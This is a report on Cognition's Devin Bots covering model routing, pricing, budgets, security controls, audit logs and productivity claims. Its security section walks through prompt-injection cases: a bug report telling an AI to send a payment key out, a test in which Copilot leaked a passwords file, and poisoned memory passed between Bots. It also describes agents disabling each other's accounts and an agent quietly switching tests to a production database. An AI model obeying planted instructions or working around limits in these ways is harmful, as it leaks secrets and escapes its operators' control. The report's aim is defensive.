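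In Cognition's *Watch Devin Fusion work*, the sidekick fetches information and skims sources, and the lead model plans the implementation. The lead then hands well-defined pieces to the sidekick and later reviews the result. According to ZenML's *Multi-Model Routing for Cost-Efficient AI Code Generation* (2026), the lead keeps decision-making authority, and Fusion can switch models during a session as the work gets harder or easier.

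Fusion saves money by sending most of the material to the sidekick and only a selection to the lead. If the lead read everything the sidekick reads, most of the saving would disappear. Yan gave the example of a file that three models each read, so the customer pays for it three times. However, the lead can miss a mistake if the selection leaves out the relevant part, much as a Bot can miss one in a child session's record.

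### Why a dearer model can be cheaper to use

An agent's harness resends the session's history to the model at every step. Model companies cache text that the same model has recently processed and charge much less for reading it again. Cognition's *Fable 5.1 in Devin and Why It’s Cheaper than Opus 5* (2026) reports that on a typical benchmark task, Claude Fable 5.1 reads about 3 million cached tokens but only 70,000 new ones, and writes 21,000. The task costs $2.68, and would have cost $4.99 before Anthropic cut the price of cached reading by three quarters.

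Claude Opus 5 costs half as much per output token, $25 per million against $50. But the average task costs $3.51 with Opus 5, because it uses more tokens and its cache reads cost twice as much. Cognition therefore prefers to compare costs per completed task.

Caching also makes it expensive to switch models carelessly. On the figures above, new input to Fable 5.1 costs about $12 per million tokens, 48 times the cached rate. Moving a session with 200,000 tokens of history to Fable 5.1 would therefore cost about $2.40 before the model did any work. Fusion reduces this cost by giving the sidekick its own cached context, so the two models can take turns without rereading everything.

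Cognition compared Fusion with two strong models on the Extended set of FrontierCode 1.1, at medium reasoning effort:

| Model or mode | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.8 | $5.84 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63.6 | $2.68 |
| Devin Fusion | 63.2 | $1.43 |

Fusion cost 47 percent less than Fable 5.1 for nearly the same score. *Devin Fusion* (Kira, 2026) reports that Cognition claimed savings of about 35 percent when Fusion came out on June 29, and Cognition now advertises savings of "up to 60%" on its product page. All of these figures come from Cognition, and each depends on the model Fusion is compared with.

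The best outside evidence for Cognition's claim comes from a different product that works in a similar way. *GitHub Copilot Fusion mixes models to achieve near-Opus 5.5 coding performance* (Franzen, 2026) reports a test by the independent firm Artificial Analysis. GitHub's system cost $5.59 per task, against $11.42 for Claude Code running Opus 5.5 at its highest setting, and scored two points lower. The two products have different harnesses, so mixing models may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result makes Cognition's claim more believable.

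The savings from a cheap model also depend on what its failures cost. Suppose each failed task takes an hour of an engineer's time, worth $100, and treat the scores as success rates, which is only roughly right. Fusion scores 0.4 points below Fable 5.1, so its extra failures cost $0.40 per task, less than the $1.25 it saves. GPT-6.1 Sol at low effort costs $0.21 per task, and Cognition reports that it scores 58.1 percent on FrontierCode 1.1. If that score is also for the Extended set, the model saves $2.47 per task compared with Fable 5.1, but its extra failures cost $5.50.

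Fusion comes out only slightly ahead in this calculation. The saving would disappear if its true success rate were more than 1.25 points below Fable 5.1's, and Cognition gives no margin of error for these scores.

### Cognition's own SWE models

Cognition's own general coding models are another source of cheap labour for a Bot. The company released SWE-1.7 in July 2026 and SWE-2 on September 10. According to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), the newer model started as Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that had already had extensive training for coding. Cognition trained it further by letting it attempt tasks and giving each attempt a reward:

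**R = S − λC**

S is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, C is its cost, and λ determines how much the cost matters. If λ were 0.1 per dollar, a success that cost $1 would earn 0.9 and one that cost $3 would earn 0.7. Each level of reasoning effort has its own λ, so one training run teaches the model to work both quickly and thoroughly.

SWE-1.7 tended to explore too much before starting simple tasks. On the 100 tasks in the Main set of FrontierCode 1.1, each run three times, it averaged 127 steps. SWE-2 at medium effort averaged 53, scored higher and cost 81 percent less. It typically made its first real edit after 18 steps, compared with 48 for SWE-1.7.

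| Benchmark | SWE-1.7 | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 42.0% | 44.2% | 50.0% | 50.9% | 53.3% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 37.7% | 68.5% | 73.0% | 67.4% | 74.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 81.5% | 88.3% | 92.8% | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 7.6% | 21.5% | 27.3% | 55.8% | 57.9% |

On the Main set, SWE-2 came within a point of Fable 5.1 and cost 64 percent less. But it solved only about half as many Terminal-Bench 4 tasks as Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. SWE-2 therefore looks well suited to routine code but not to the hardest parts of a project. If a Bot misjudges how hard a task is, it will either overpay or get worse code.

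### What customers pay for

Cognition hasn't published a price for a Bot. A week after the launch, Cognition's *Billing* listed prices only for Devin as a whole, so customers presumably pay for the work a Bot and its sessions do.

| Plan | Price per month | Use included |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Limited use for one person |
| Pro | $20 | A daily and weekly allowance for one person |
| Max | $200 | A much larger weekly allowance for one person |
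| Teams | $80 or more | Up to 200 people, in full seats at $40 with a Pro-sized allowance or free seats that use shared credits |
| Enterprise | Set by contract | ACUs at the contract rate |

People on the paid individual and team plans can buy credits once their allowance runs out. On the Teams plan, automations and Devin Review use the shared credits even if members still have some of their allowance left. Because Bots set up their own schedules and triggers, a Bot could spend a small team's credits while the allowance on its paid seats goes unused. An administrator can limit how much each session spends but not the number of sessions this way, so a busy Bot can keep spending if the account buys more credits automatically.

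Customers on Pro, Max and Teams can also link a personal ChatGPT subscription to pay for OpenAI's models in sessions they own. The subscription doesn't cover machine time or automations that run under another identity, so it may not help much with a shared Bot. Linking it also makes cloud Fusion use OpenAI models for both roles.

Enterprise customers pay in ACUs, which have no public dollar price. eesel AI's *Devin Fusion pricing* quotes Cognition's definition of an ACU as a measure of "agent effort" that grows with the computation used and depends on the model. In 2025, when individual customers also paid in ACUs, VentureBeat's *Devin 2.0 is here* gave a price of $2.25 each. At that rate 5,000 ACUs would cost $11,250, but this is only a rough guide because today's enterprise unit is different and large customers negotiate their own rates.

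Devin's usage depends mostly on the number and complexity of its actions, such as planning, reading code and operating a browser. Machine time is usually a small part of the total, although Windows sessions use about 9 percent more than Linux ones. Devin uses almost nothing while it waits for a person or a test suite. By default, an idle session goes to sleep after five minutes and then uses nothing, so the sleeping booking session adds nothing to the bill if the product manager takes two days to choose a payment service.

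### Budgets for a whole company

Enterprise customers can limit spending with budgets, a beta feature available only on request. Budgets form a tree with up to three levels. The Account budget at the top covers the whole company, and departments or projects can have smaller budgets below it. Each budget can cover one or more "organizations", Devin's name for the separate workspaces in a company's account, and each organization belongs to exactly one budget.

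A team's usage counts towards its own budget and every budget above it. In Cognition's example, a company allows 100,000 ACUs a month, of which Engineering can use 30,000. Engineering's Payments and Search teams have separate budgets, whose limits may add up to more than 30,000. If Search uses most of Engineering's allowance, Payments may have to stop before reaching its own limit.

When a budget runs out, active sessions go to sleep and new ones can't start. Work resumes in the next monthly window or when an administrator raises the limit. The same limit applies to Devin Review, so a Bot that uses up the budget also stops automatic review of code that people in the same workspace write by hand. A team that depends on those reviews could put the Bot in a different workspace with its own budget.

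The system also has monthly limits for individual users, but each applies to only one budget. A limit of 300 ACUs per person in Engineering doesn't restrict what the same person uses in Payments.

Shao reports that each Bot can have its own budget, measured against its results. Cognition's documentation describes budgets for workspaces and limits for users, but nothing for individual Bots, so Shao is probably describing a separate, undocumented control. A company could get much the same effect by giving a Bot its own workspace. Either way, the Bot's sessions should count towards the budgets above its workspace.

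### The day a migration stops

One of Cognition's examples is a software migration project with a budget of 5,000 ACUs a month and a limit of 1,000 per person. Suppose a Bot runs the project and the monthly window has 30 days. Cognition doesn't publish typical figures for a Bot's sessions, so all the daily rates here are assumptions.

If the Bot runs 20 sessions a day and each uses 15 ACUs, it uses 300 ACUs a day and reaches the 5,000-ACU limit two thirds of the way through day 17. Unless somebody raises the limit, work then stops for almost two weeks.

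| Sessions per day | ACUs per session | ACUs per day | Work stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 150 | Not this month |
| 20 | 15 | 300 | Day 17 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | Day 13 |
| 40 | 15 | 600 | Day 9 |

The per-person limit could stop the Bot much earlier. If all its sessions count toward the limit of the engineer who set it up, the Bot reaches 1,000 ACUs on day 4. The documentation doesn't specify whose limit applies to a Bot, so a company should find out before the project starts.

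A long pause could also lose some of the work in progress. Cognition doesn't let anyone continue a session after 30 days. If that period runs from the start of the session, one that began on day 1 will be too old, or almost too old, to continue when the next window opens. The Bot would then have to start a new session from the saved code and its notes. An engineer who notices the rate in the first week can avoid this by limiting the Bot to ten sessions a day or asking for a higher limit.

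### Why a Bot's spending is hard to predict

Engineers who start every session themselves have at least a rough idea of how many they will need, but a Bot decides the number as it works. If it finds on day 5 that the migration affects twice as much code as expected and goes from 20 sessions a day to 40, the 5,000 ACUs run out on day 11.

Sessions also create work for other sessions. One may find a bug, need another to repair a merge conflict, or turn out to be too large and need splitting. Let r be the average number of further sessions that each session leads to. If r is below 1, a project that starts with n sessions will eventually need

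**n / (1 − r)**

If each session leads to an average of r further sessions, a project that starts with 100 sessions needs 125 in total when r is 0.2, 200 when it is 0.5 and 500 when it is 0.8. At 15 ACUs per session, those totals use 1,875, 3,000 and 7,500 ACUs. Nobody can measure r before the project starts, and a moderate error in estimating it can put the project over budget. If two Bots keep undoing each other's changes, r can reach 1 and the work never ends.

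The choice of model adds more uncertainty. A Bot may need a stronger model for a part that looked routine, and the cost can multiply if many agents use it. In its documentation, Cognition warns of this for the command-line version, where a general-purpose helper agent runs on the same model as the agent that started it, so each helper under an expensive model adds another expensive session.

In *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents*, Pike attributes much of the recent worry about spending to agents that run in the cloud. An engineer can keep track of only a few agents on a laptop, which limits the cost. Bots remove that limit. Wu told Shao that developers will want to optimise cost because Bots "do way more work than before".

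A manager can restore a limit on spending by capping both the number of sessions and the cost of each one. For example, the kickflow Bot stops starting improvements when ten pull requests are waiting for review, and a coordinator can give each managed Devin a maximum number of ACUs. A team needs both limits because one session can run up a large bill, and so can many cheap ones.

Cognition's *Devin Coach* describes another way to reduce waste, a tool that checks prompts in the input box and suggests changes before a person sends them. It may help with the instructions people give a Bot, but the briefs a Bot writes for its child sessions don't pass through the input box.

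### A budget measured against results

To compare a Bot's spending with its results, a company needs a unit of useful work. For Devin as a whole, Cognition uses the estimated time a human engineer would have needed to do the same work. *AI should earn its keep* (Wu, 2026) describes an agent that reads each completed session and estimates this time if it judges that the session produced anything useful. A session counts as zero if nobody merged any of its pull requests.

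Cognition checked these estimates against how long engineers at its enterprise customers said the work would have taken them. It also offers those customers a guarantee. Near the end of an annual contract, it converts the hours into money at a standard rate, and if the total is less than the customer paid, Cognition gives the customer credits worth up to $10 million.

The same measure could work for a single Bot. Suppose one uses 600 ACUs in a month and produces 80 useful hours, so each hour takes 7.5 ACUs. If it uses 600 again the next month but produces only 20 useful hours, each hour takes 30, and somebody should find out why before renewing the budget. In October Cognition introduced a similar idea for people, with approvals that let engineers who use AI efficiently use more of it. It hasn't said whether Bots' budgets work this way.

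Estimates for one Bot will be less reliable than those for a large company. Wu says the individual errors average out over many tasks, but a Bot may complete only a few dozen in a month. If the estimator consistently overrates one kind of work, averaging over more tasks won't correct the error. A Bot that tidies code could appear much more productive than one that finds serious bugs because it produces more changes that people merge.

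Hours also don't measure whether the work was worth doing, and Wu acknowledges that a company must still judge the business value of each task. For a Latency Optimizer, comparing the ACUs with the improvement in response times makes more sense. For a Bot that builds features, merged pull requests are a reasonable starting point as long as people merge them. If Autoapprover approves the Bot's code and the repository merges it automatically, the Bot can be credited with useful hours for changes that no person wanted. A team that sets budgets this way should count only the changes an engineer has accepted, and subtract any it later reverts.

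## What a Bot may access, change and leave on record

A budget limits how much work a Bot does, but one cheap session can still do serious harm. Suppose the company behind the fitness-class app has a Bot that watches its support channel, and a customer's bug report includes a sentence telling any AI that reads it to send the app's payment key to a website. An engineer would ignore or report the sentence, but a language model receives the bug report in the same stream of text as its real instructions and may follow the sentence as if the team had written it.

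In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in content that an agent reads, to make the agent act against its user's wishes. Models refuse many such instructions but not all, so the risk depends a lot on what the agent could do if it followed them.

### Why a Bot is more exposed than a single session

*Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of this kind of attack. The security firm Adversa AI had GitHub's command-line Copilot, in a mode that carries out steps without asking, read a web page containing hidden instructions. The attacker's server received the contents of a file of production passwords and keys 28 seconds later, and nothing on the screen showed that a file had left the machine.

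One model carried out the attack in half of the attempts, while two others refused. If Copilot chooses the model automatically, the user can't see which one is processing the page. A Bot also chooses its own models. In Fusion, the cheaper sidekick model skims the sources, so the first model to process a hidden instruction may not be the one best able to recognise it.

That test was on Copilot. Adversa AI's *Devin Agent Security Risks* rates Devin's overall risk as "high" and the damage a successful attack could do as "critical". By default, Devin runs code, browses the web and handles secrets without asking for approval of each action, and its stored knowledge carries over between sessions. Adversa AI assessed Devin's design and default settings, so the ratings don't show how often an attack would succeed. A company could reduce the risk considerably by changing the defaults.

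Bots are more exposed to hidden instructions because they read so much. A session that fixes one bug may read a ticket and a few web pages, while a Bot may read a support channel, pull request comments, monitoring alerts and messages from other Bots every day for months. Suppose a Bot reads 500 pieces of outside text a day, one in 10,000 contains a hidden instruction, and the model follows one in 20 of those instructions. The Bot then has about a 20 percent chance of following at least one within 90 days. These rates are assumptions, but the example shows that a model that resists 95 percent of attacks may still not be safe enough for a Bot.

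A single successful attack can also persist through memory. If the Bot saves "attach the settings file to every bug report" as a team preference, sessions that start next month may follow it without seeing the message it came from. Dreaming could make this worse by merging the false preference with real ones and losing the record of its source.

Some of Devin's defaults reduce its exposure to hidden instructions. According to Cognition's *Bot comment settings*, Devin ignores comments from other companies' bots on pull requests unless an organisation's administrator changes this. This is meant to prevent endless loops of bots answering each other, but it also closes one route for hidden instructions. An administrator must also opt in before automations can respond to public GitHub repositories, where any stranger may be able to post an issue. Cognition also offers AI Guardrails, which it says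 screens user messages for prompt injection and attempts to extract data. Hidden instructions often arrive in web pages or files, so this screening may miss them.

### The controls and where they stop

| Control | Who sets it | What it prevents | What it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cloud machine | Cognition, by default | Access to files and passwords on an engineer's laptop | Misuse of anything the team gives the session |
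| Repository and tool permissions | Administrators | Access to other repositories and tools | Bad changes in the permitted ones |
| Secrets | Whoever saves and shares them | Use by sessions without access to them | Misuse by a session that has them |
| Security profile | People with a special permission | Use of tools or git access beyond its limits | Anything, if a team can opt out of it |
| Network allowlist | The same people, as part of a profile | Connections to unlisted sites | Leaks through listed sites or connected tools |
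| Rules on who may message | Set for each Bot | Direct orders from everyone else | Hidden instructions in what the Bot reads |
| Outposts | The company that runs the machines | Running sessions on Cognition's machines | Connections to unlisted sites, unless the company blocks them |

**Cloud machines.** An agent on a laptop normally runs with its user's access, so it can open every file and reach every server that the user can. Wu told Shao that Bots run on separate cloud computers to keep them away from the passwords and keys on engineers' laptops. This is an advantage that takes no effort from the user. But the cloud machine still holds the team's code and whatever keys the session needs, and it may also hold website logins. Devin lets a user log in to a website once and save the browser profile, so that every future session starts already logged in. That is convenient for testing an app,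 but if the agent obeys a hidden instruction, it can act on that website as a logged-in user.

When connecting Devin to GitHub, an administrator chooses which repositories it can use. Under sharing rules that Cognition is introducing gradually, shared Bots get only the repositories and other resources that someone has explicitly given them, rather than every repository their owner can open. These rules are off by default, and an enterprise has to ask Cognition to turn them on. Enterprise administrators can stop Devin from using some of its GitHub permissions, including those for deployments and software packages.

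None of this protects the code the Bot is supposed to change. The Bot that builds the waiting list has to be able to edit the Android app, so it can also break the app. Code review and the repository's rules have to catch that.

Devin can store secrets for an organisation, a person, a repository or a single session. A new secret in an organisation is available to everyone there unless the person adding it chooses a smaller group. A session secret lasts only as long as its session. Devin can also get short-lived access to cloud services such as Amazon's, without a permanent key that could be stolen.

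A session that can use a key can usually also leak it, so it is safest not to give the Bot the key. The session writing the waiting list needs at most a payment-service test key, which can't move real money. The Bot that reads customers' bug reports doesn't need a payment key.

### Security profiles

A security profile is a reusable set of restrictions on a session's network access, connected tools and use of git. According to Cognition's *Security profiles*, a profile can apply to a whole enterprise, one of its organizations, everything automations start, one automation or a single session. A Bot can also have a profile for the sessions it starts. Creating or changing a profile requires the "Manage security profiles" permission, which a company can give to a security team without making the team full administrators.

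Every profile is either recommended or mandatory. A recommended profile is a default that people with the right permission can replace or opt out of at a lower level. A mandatory profile sets a limit that lower levels can tighten but not loosen. Suppose an enterprise's mandatory profile allows a package registry and a map service, and the Android team's profile allows the same registry and a crash-reporting service. The team's sessions can reach only the registry, because it is the only site on both lists.

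Cognition ranks the levels from the enterprise down to the single session. The ranking doesn't include the Bot's own profile, so it is unclear which profile applies if a Bot and an automation it has set up have different recommended profiles. This matters much less if a mandatory profile is set at the enterprise level.

Child sessions follow the same chain of profiles as their parent, so a Bot can't escape a restriction by delegating the work. This is probably the most important rule here for Bots, since they delegate almost everything.

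Changes take effect in a running session only when it restarts or wakes from sleep. Until then, the session can still use a site that an administrator has removed from the list of allowed sites. In an emergency, the administrator should therefore also put the Bot's active sessions to sleep.

A profile can make git access read-only, which suits a Bot that only sorts bug reports. It can also remove the token that lets Devin call GitHub's API directly, though sessions can still work on code through Devin's own git connection. Another option stops sessions from starting child sessions, editing shared knowledge or managing schedules, which would keep a hijacked session from spreading its instructions in those ways. But Cognition doesn't list Memory notes among the things this option protects, so it may not cover them.

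### What a network limit can miss

The network allowlist specifies the sites and addresses that a session's machine may contact, and blocks all other outbound connections. It covers shell commands, browsing and package installation. According to Shao, Cognition's network controls are meant to prevent unauthorised data transfers even if a model follows hidden instructions. In the support-channel example, the session could read the bug report and try to send the payment key, but the transfer would fail because the attacker's website isn't on the list.

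Devin can see the list and request a site that isn't on it. An approval lasts for that session by default and can't exceed a mandatory profile. In Microsoft Teams, the request card can also let a person add the site to the profile or automation behind the session. An engineer who wants to unblock one session could therefore open the site to many others, although a mandatory profile above would still apply.

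An allowlist controls where data can go but not what the session sends there. The connection to the team's repositories stays open under every profile because Devin can't work without it. If one of those repositories is public, a session with write access could publish a key by saving it in a file and pushing the change.

Connected tools are a larger gap. Devin reaches services such as Datadog or Microsoft 365 through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to other software. Sessions can use every MCP server installed in their organisation unless a profile limits them. The network allowlist doesn't apply to MCP servers, and their tools run from Devin's servers instead of the session's machine. The Microsoft 365 connection now requests permission by default to send mail and post in Teams, so a session that can't open outside websites might still be able to email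 the payment key to a stranger.

A team can close this gap by also setting an allowlist for MCP servers. Administrators can set individual tools to Allow, Needs approval or Block. For a Bot that reads calendars but doesn't need to send email, they could allow the calendar tool and block the mail tool.

Snapshot builds are another exception. Devin starts sessions from saved snapshots of a machine, and building a snapshot often means downloading software from many sites. Cognition therefore lets a company give builds a looser network policy, or none, even when the profile for sessions is mandatory. A malicious package installed during the build could contact any site at that point. It would also be on every machine made from the snapshot, though each session's own network limits would apply when the package ran there.

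A company can run Devin's sessions on its own machines, which Cognition calls Outposts. This gives the company control over the hardware. The limits on MCP servers, git access and tokens still work because Devin applies them from its own cloud. But Devin doesn't install firewall rules on a customer's computers. It only publishes an allowlist for each session, which the company has to enforce itself, for example with a firewall on each virtual machine.

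If nobody sets that up, a session on an Outpost can reach anything its machine can, which could include internal databases that a session in Cognition's cloud would never reach. The settings page would still show a mandatory network policy. Before trusting that policy, an engineer should start a session on the Outpost and try to open a site that isn't on the list.

### Who may give a Bot orders

Each Bot has a setting for who can message it, and one option is anyone in the Slack workspace. That may be fine in a small company, but a large workspace can include contractors and people from other departments who have no access to the Android code. If they can instruct a Bot that does have access, they can change the code through it.

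Cognition is starting to limit who can instruct Devin in ordinary Slack threads. Under its new sharing rules, only people with access to a session can give that session instructions. When someone else replies, the session's page shows the message with a note that Devin didn't see it.

Messages between Bots need the same care. Suppose one Bot reads customers' bug reports but can't change code, while a Developer Bot can. If the first Bot passes on a report with the attacker's sentence still in it, the Developer Bot receives that sentence from a source it trusts. The restriction on the first Bot then protects very little. Anyone who lets a group of Bots message each other should consider what the most powerful Bot can do and what the most exposed one reads.

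### What a person has to approve

Devin asks people for several kinds of permission, including permission to access a website, use a credential or use an MCP tool. Requests to use an MCP tool appear on a card, where a person can allow the tool once, for the whole session or always. The card now shows whether "Always allow" covers only that person's sessions or everyone in the organisation. If it covers everyone, one person clearing a queue of requests could remove a check for all their colleagues.

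Automations require more caution than most of these requests. A Bot sets up its own schedules and triggers, which keep starting work after the original conversation ends. If the Bot obeys a hidden instruction to check a certain web page every night, the attacker gets a new chance to instruct it each time.

Every Bot has an "Auto-approve automations" setting that lets it save automations without anybody reviewing them. Enterprise administrators can override this under "Trigger policies" and require a person to approve every Bot's automations. This seems worth doing at first, because a Bot like kickflow's needs only a few automations, so approving them takes a minute or two and an unexpected request would stand out. The case for this is weaker when a Bot changes its schedule every day, because people soon stop reading requests that they always approve.

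### Local Hands

Cognition's release notes mention a feature called Local Hands without defining it. The name suggests that a Bot can act on a person's own computer. Two of its modes are Smart and Bypass. Smart presumably lets Devin judge which actions need approval. In Devin's command-line version, Bypass lets the agent run anything without isolation from the rest of the computer. If Bypass means the same in Local Hands, a Bot could run any command on the person's computer.

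Neither mode now works "when any Bot holding this Bot is reachable by outsiders", and Devin tells the user why. Without this rule, a stranger who could message the Bot might get it to run commands on an employee's laptop, where the passwords are. That would undo the main benefit of separate cloud machines. The wording also seems to cover an outsider who reaches the Bot through another Bot that controls it.

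The rule is sensible, but it is based on who can message the Bot, not on what the Bot reads. A Bot that only employees can message may still open a web page with hidden instructions. It is safest to keep Local Hands off for any Bot that reads text from outside the company, even if no outsider can message it.

### When the agent works around a limit itself

An agent can also do damage without an attacker. In Anthropic's experiment, the agents converting the same program disabled each other's accounts. A Bot that works for weeks will run into many obstacles, and it may work around one instead of stopping. For example, if a session can't run its tests because the test database is down, it might report the problem, or it might find the address of the production database in an old settings file and run the tests on that database instead.

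An instruction in AGENTS.md never to touch production would help only if the model followed it. A network allowlist that omits the production database would block the session from reaching it regardless of the model's judgement, so it works equally well whether an attacker tricks the agent or the agent takes a shortcut. Devin can also request that a missing site be added, which helps a little by giving it a legitimate way to continue.

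In the example of the stolen payment key, the best protection is likewise to keep the key away from the Bot that reads the support channel. Mandatory lists of sites and MCP servers are the next best protection, because they can stop the Bot from sending out a key it has. Requiring approval for automations wouldn't prevent the first theft, but it could stop a hidden instruction from becoming a nightly job. A separate cloud machine wouldn't help here, because the team put the key on that machine.

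### What the audit log records

Devin keeps an audit log so that, if something goes wrong, the team can find out which agent did it and who asked for it. A version of Cognition's technical specification from before the Bots' launch lists about 175 kinds of event. Each record has the time, the type of action, the organisation, fields for the user or the service user (an account that belongs to a program), and a free-form field for further details.

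| The list includes | The list doesn't include |
|---|---|
| Creating, stopping or messaging a session | The commands that a session runs |
| Responses to permission requests | The use of an MCP tool |
| Creating, changing or triggering an automation | Creating or changing a Bot |
| Creating, changing or deleting a secret | A session's use of a secret |
| Changes to security profiles | Merging a pull request |
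| Violations of AI Guardrails | Saving a Memory note |

Some of the missing events leave traces elsewhere. A session's record contains its commands, and the code host's history shows who merged a change. Cognition may also have added events for Bots since the launch. But someone investigating the payment key couldn't rely on this list for the most useful facts, which are when a session used the key and where the session sent it.

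AI Guardrails keep more detail on violations. According to Cognition's *Release notes* for its programming interface, each record includes the message that triggered the guardrail, the reasoning, a confidence score and the action taken. These records could help a team find failed attacks.

It is less clear how long the records last. Cognition's *Get Audit Logs* gives no retention period. It covers an older interface that only enterprise administrators can use, while the newer one offers the log for a single organisation as well as for the whole enterprise. The security documents on Cognition's *Trust Center* may contain some of the answers, but customers can read them only after signing a confidentiality agreement. A Bot's mistakes can take months to appear, so a company that needs old records should keep its own copies. Devin appears to have a feature for this, since the specification lists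 audit-log exports among its events.

### Tracing the waiting list

If customers start losing their places on the Android app's waiting list, an engineer can find out where the faulty code came from by working backwards from the merged change.

1. The code host's history leads from the faulty line to the pull request and shows who merged it.
2. The description of the pull request has a link to the Devin session and details of who requested it. Devin adds these by default.
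3. The session's record shows its brief, its commands and its test results. It also has the identifier of its parent session.
4. The parent's record should show why the Bot started the work. Devin labels messages in a session with the sender's name, so the engineer can find the product manager's request from Slack.
5. The audit log adds the times at which the sessions started, and any permission that someone gave on the way.

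Cognition documents each of these links for Devin sessions in general, but it hasn't published a complete example for a Bot. The second link is the easiest to lose. Administrators can turn off the session details in pull requests, perhaps because the repository is public, and the engineer then has to search for the right session. If another session has taken over a pull request, Devin's link leads to the new session, which may not have written the faulty line.

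The person named on a record may not have started the session, because a service user can create one on someone else's behalf. It is also unclear whether a Bot appears in the log under its own name, as a service user or as the person who set it up. A company can find out in a few minutes by giving a new Bot a small task and then reading the log.

Even a complete trail may not show why the Bot made the decision. Suppose it gave free places to the wrong customers because of a note it saved in October, after a conversation with a designer. The trail from the pull request leads to the product manager's request, which didn't cover the order of the list. The engineer would find the cause only if the note had a date and a source, or if the Bot had quoted it in the brief.

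An automation may start work that no person requested. If the Bot created the automation and the switch approved it automatically, the record could lead back only to a rule that no person ever read. If a person had to approve the automation, the engineer could at least ask them about it.

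## What the reported productivity figures show

A company may not know whether a Bot saves time, even if it can trace every pull request the Bot opens. Three figures from around the launch suggest that Bots save a lot of time.

| Claim | What it counts | Compared with | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 times more merged pull requests per message | Accepted changes for each message sent | Presumably Devin without a Bot | Cognition |
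| From 50 to about 1,900 pull requests a week | Pull requests, which may or may not have merged | The same engineer's earlier work | One engineer, working on the game Monster Walk |
| Tenfold growth in usage in two weeks | "Usage", which could mean sessions, messages or ACUs | The start of those two weeks | Cognition, for dozens of early customers |

### Merged pull requests per message

Cognition built Bots so that engineers wouldn't have to instruct every agent themselves, so it makes sense for it to track merged pull requests per message. But this ratio can rise when people send fewer messages, even if they also get less done. Suppose a team using ordinary Devin sends 20 messages and merges 10 pull requests, a ratio of 0.5. If it sends 4 messages and merges 9 pull requests with a Bot, the ratio rises to 2.25 even though the team merged one fewer pull request.

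That could still be worthwhile if writing messages took up most of the team's time. If each message takes three minutes to write and each pull request takes 15 minutes to review, the team spends 210 minutes on its 10 merges with ordinary Devin, or 21 minutes each. With the Bot, it spends 147 minutes on 9 merges, or about 16 minutes each. By this measure, the Bot makes people only about 1.3 times as productive, because they still have to review the code.

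The result also depends on how long Cognition counted. Once set up, kickflow's Bot starts work every morning without a message, so each later merge raises the ratio. The same Bot would have a much higher ratio over two months than over two days.

Teams may also give Bots different work from what they give ordinary Devin. Suppose a routine update takes one message and a new feature takes nine, whichever tool the team uses. Merging one update and nine features with ordinary Devin then takes 82 messages, while merging nine updates and one feature with a Bot takes 18. The Bot gets about 4.6 times as many merges per message, even though the two tools are equally good at both jobs. This is a realistic concern because many of Cognition's templates are for small, repetitive improvements.

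### From 50 pull requests a week to 1,900

The engineer with 1,900 pull requests a week was running Monster Walk, a mobile fitness game, with about 20 agents. In *How Jenny Xu became an AI believer, sold Talofa Games*, Takahashi (2026) interviewed Jenny Xu, chief executive of the game's studio. Xu described the company as a "one-woman team" that Devin had fully automated, so the engineer is almost certainly Xu.

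Xu has close ties to Cognition. She met its founders Scott Wu and Steven Hao at a startup programme in San Francisco and has sold Talofa Games to the company. She now leads Devin for Gaming, recruiting game developers to the product. The sale became public on December 2, 15 days after the launch of Bots, so the two sides may well have been negotiating when the figure appeared. The figure may still be accurate, but it doesn't come from an independent customer.

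The figure of 1,900 a week also covers too short a period to be an average over a long project. Xu told Takahashi that she had started using Devin daily about four weeks earlier, in early November. By the launch, she had used it daily for roughly two weeks.

Twenty agents could plausibly produce 1,900 pull requests a week. Each would need to open 95, or one every 106 minutes around the clock. A person can't read them at that rate, because a 40-hour week with no other work leaves about 76 seconds for each. At 50 a week, Xu would have had 48 minutes for each. Spending even ten minutes on each of the 1,900 would take 317 hours, or about eight people working full time.

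Most of these changes, if they were merged, must therefore have gone in without careful human review. That may be acceptable in a small game, where a bad update spoils some players' evening, but it would be reckless in a bank's payment system. Even for the game, the number of pull requests is a poor measure of progress, because an agent can split one large change into ten small ones.

Results for players would be better evidence. *健身遊戲新創賣給 Cognition AI 創辦人接掌遊戲 AI 業務* (方, 2026) gives three from Xu's account. The game's loading time fell from about three minutes to 10 seconds, revenue rose sixfold, and the time players spent playing rose 50 percent. The loading time is the most convincing because anyone with a phone could have checked it, and code alone can produce a faster start. A three-minute wait also suggests that the game had easy problems left to fix.

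Revenue is harder to interpret because the report gives no amounts, and a game that launched a few years ago may have been earning very little. A new item for sale, an advertising campaign or a seasonal event could also have contributed. Still, Xu's most plausible achievement is keeping a game running when it no longer had a team. She told Takahashi that automating the company was the only way to keep supporting it. For a studio whose alternative is shutting the game down, even mediocre code from a Bot might be worth having.

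### Tenfold growth from a small start

Shao reports Cognition's claim that usage grew tenfold in two weeks across dozens of early-access customers. At that rate, usage doubles about every four days. No product can sustain that for long, but it is normal for one that has just reached its first users. For example, if 40 companies each go from one Bot session a day to ten, usage grows tenfold with no new customers.

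Growth in usage is weaker evidence that people find Bots helpful than it is for ordinary software, because Bots start their own sessions, while ordinary software is used only when somebody chooses to open it. For example, two Bots that kept undoing each other's changes would increase usage without helping anyone. The number of customers still running and paying for a Bot after three months would be much more informative.

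Cognition has since reported that daily merged pull requests from Devin rose 95 percent between its September funding round and December 3. Merges are a better measure than usage, but this figure covers every kind of Devin session, and Bots were generally available for only the last 16 days of the period. The company's revenue run rate grew more slowly over the same months, by about 56 percent, perhaps because Devin became cheaper to run or because the pull requests got smaller.

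### How often people merge Devin's work

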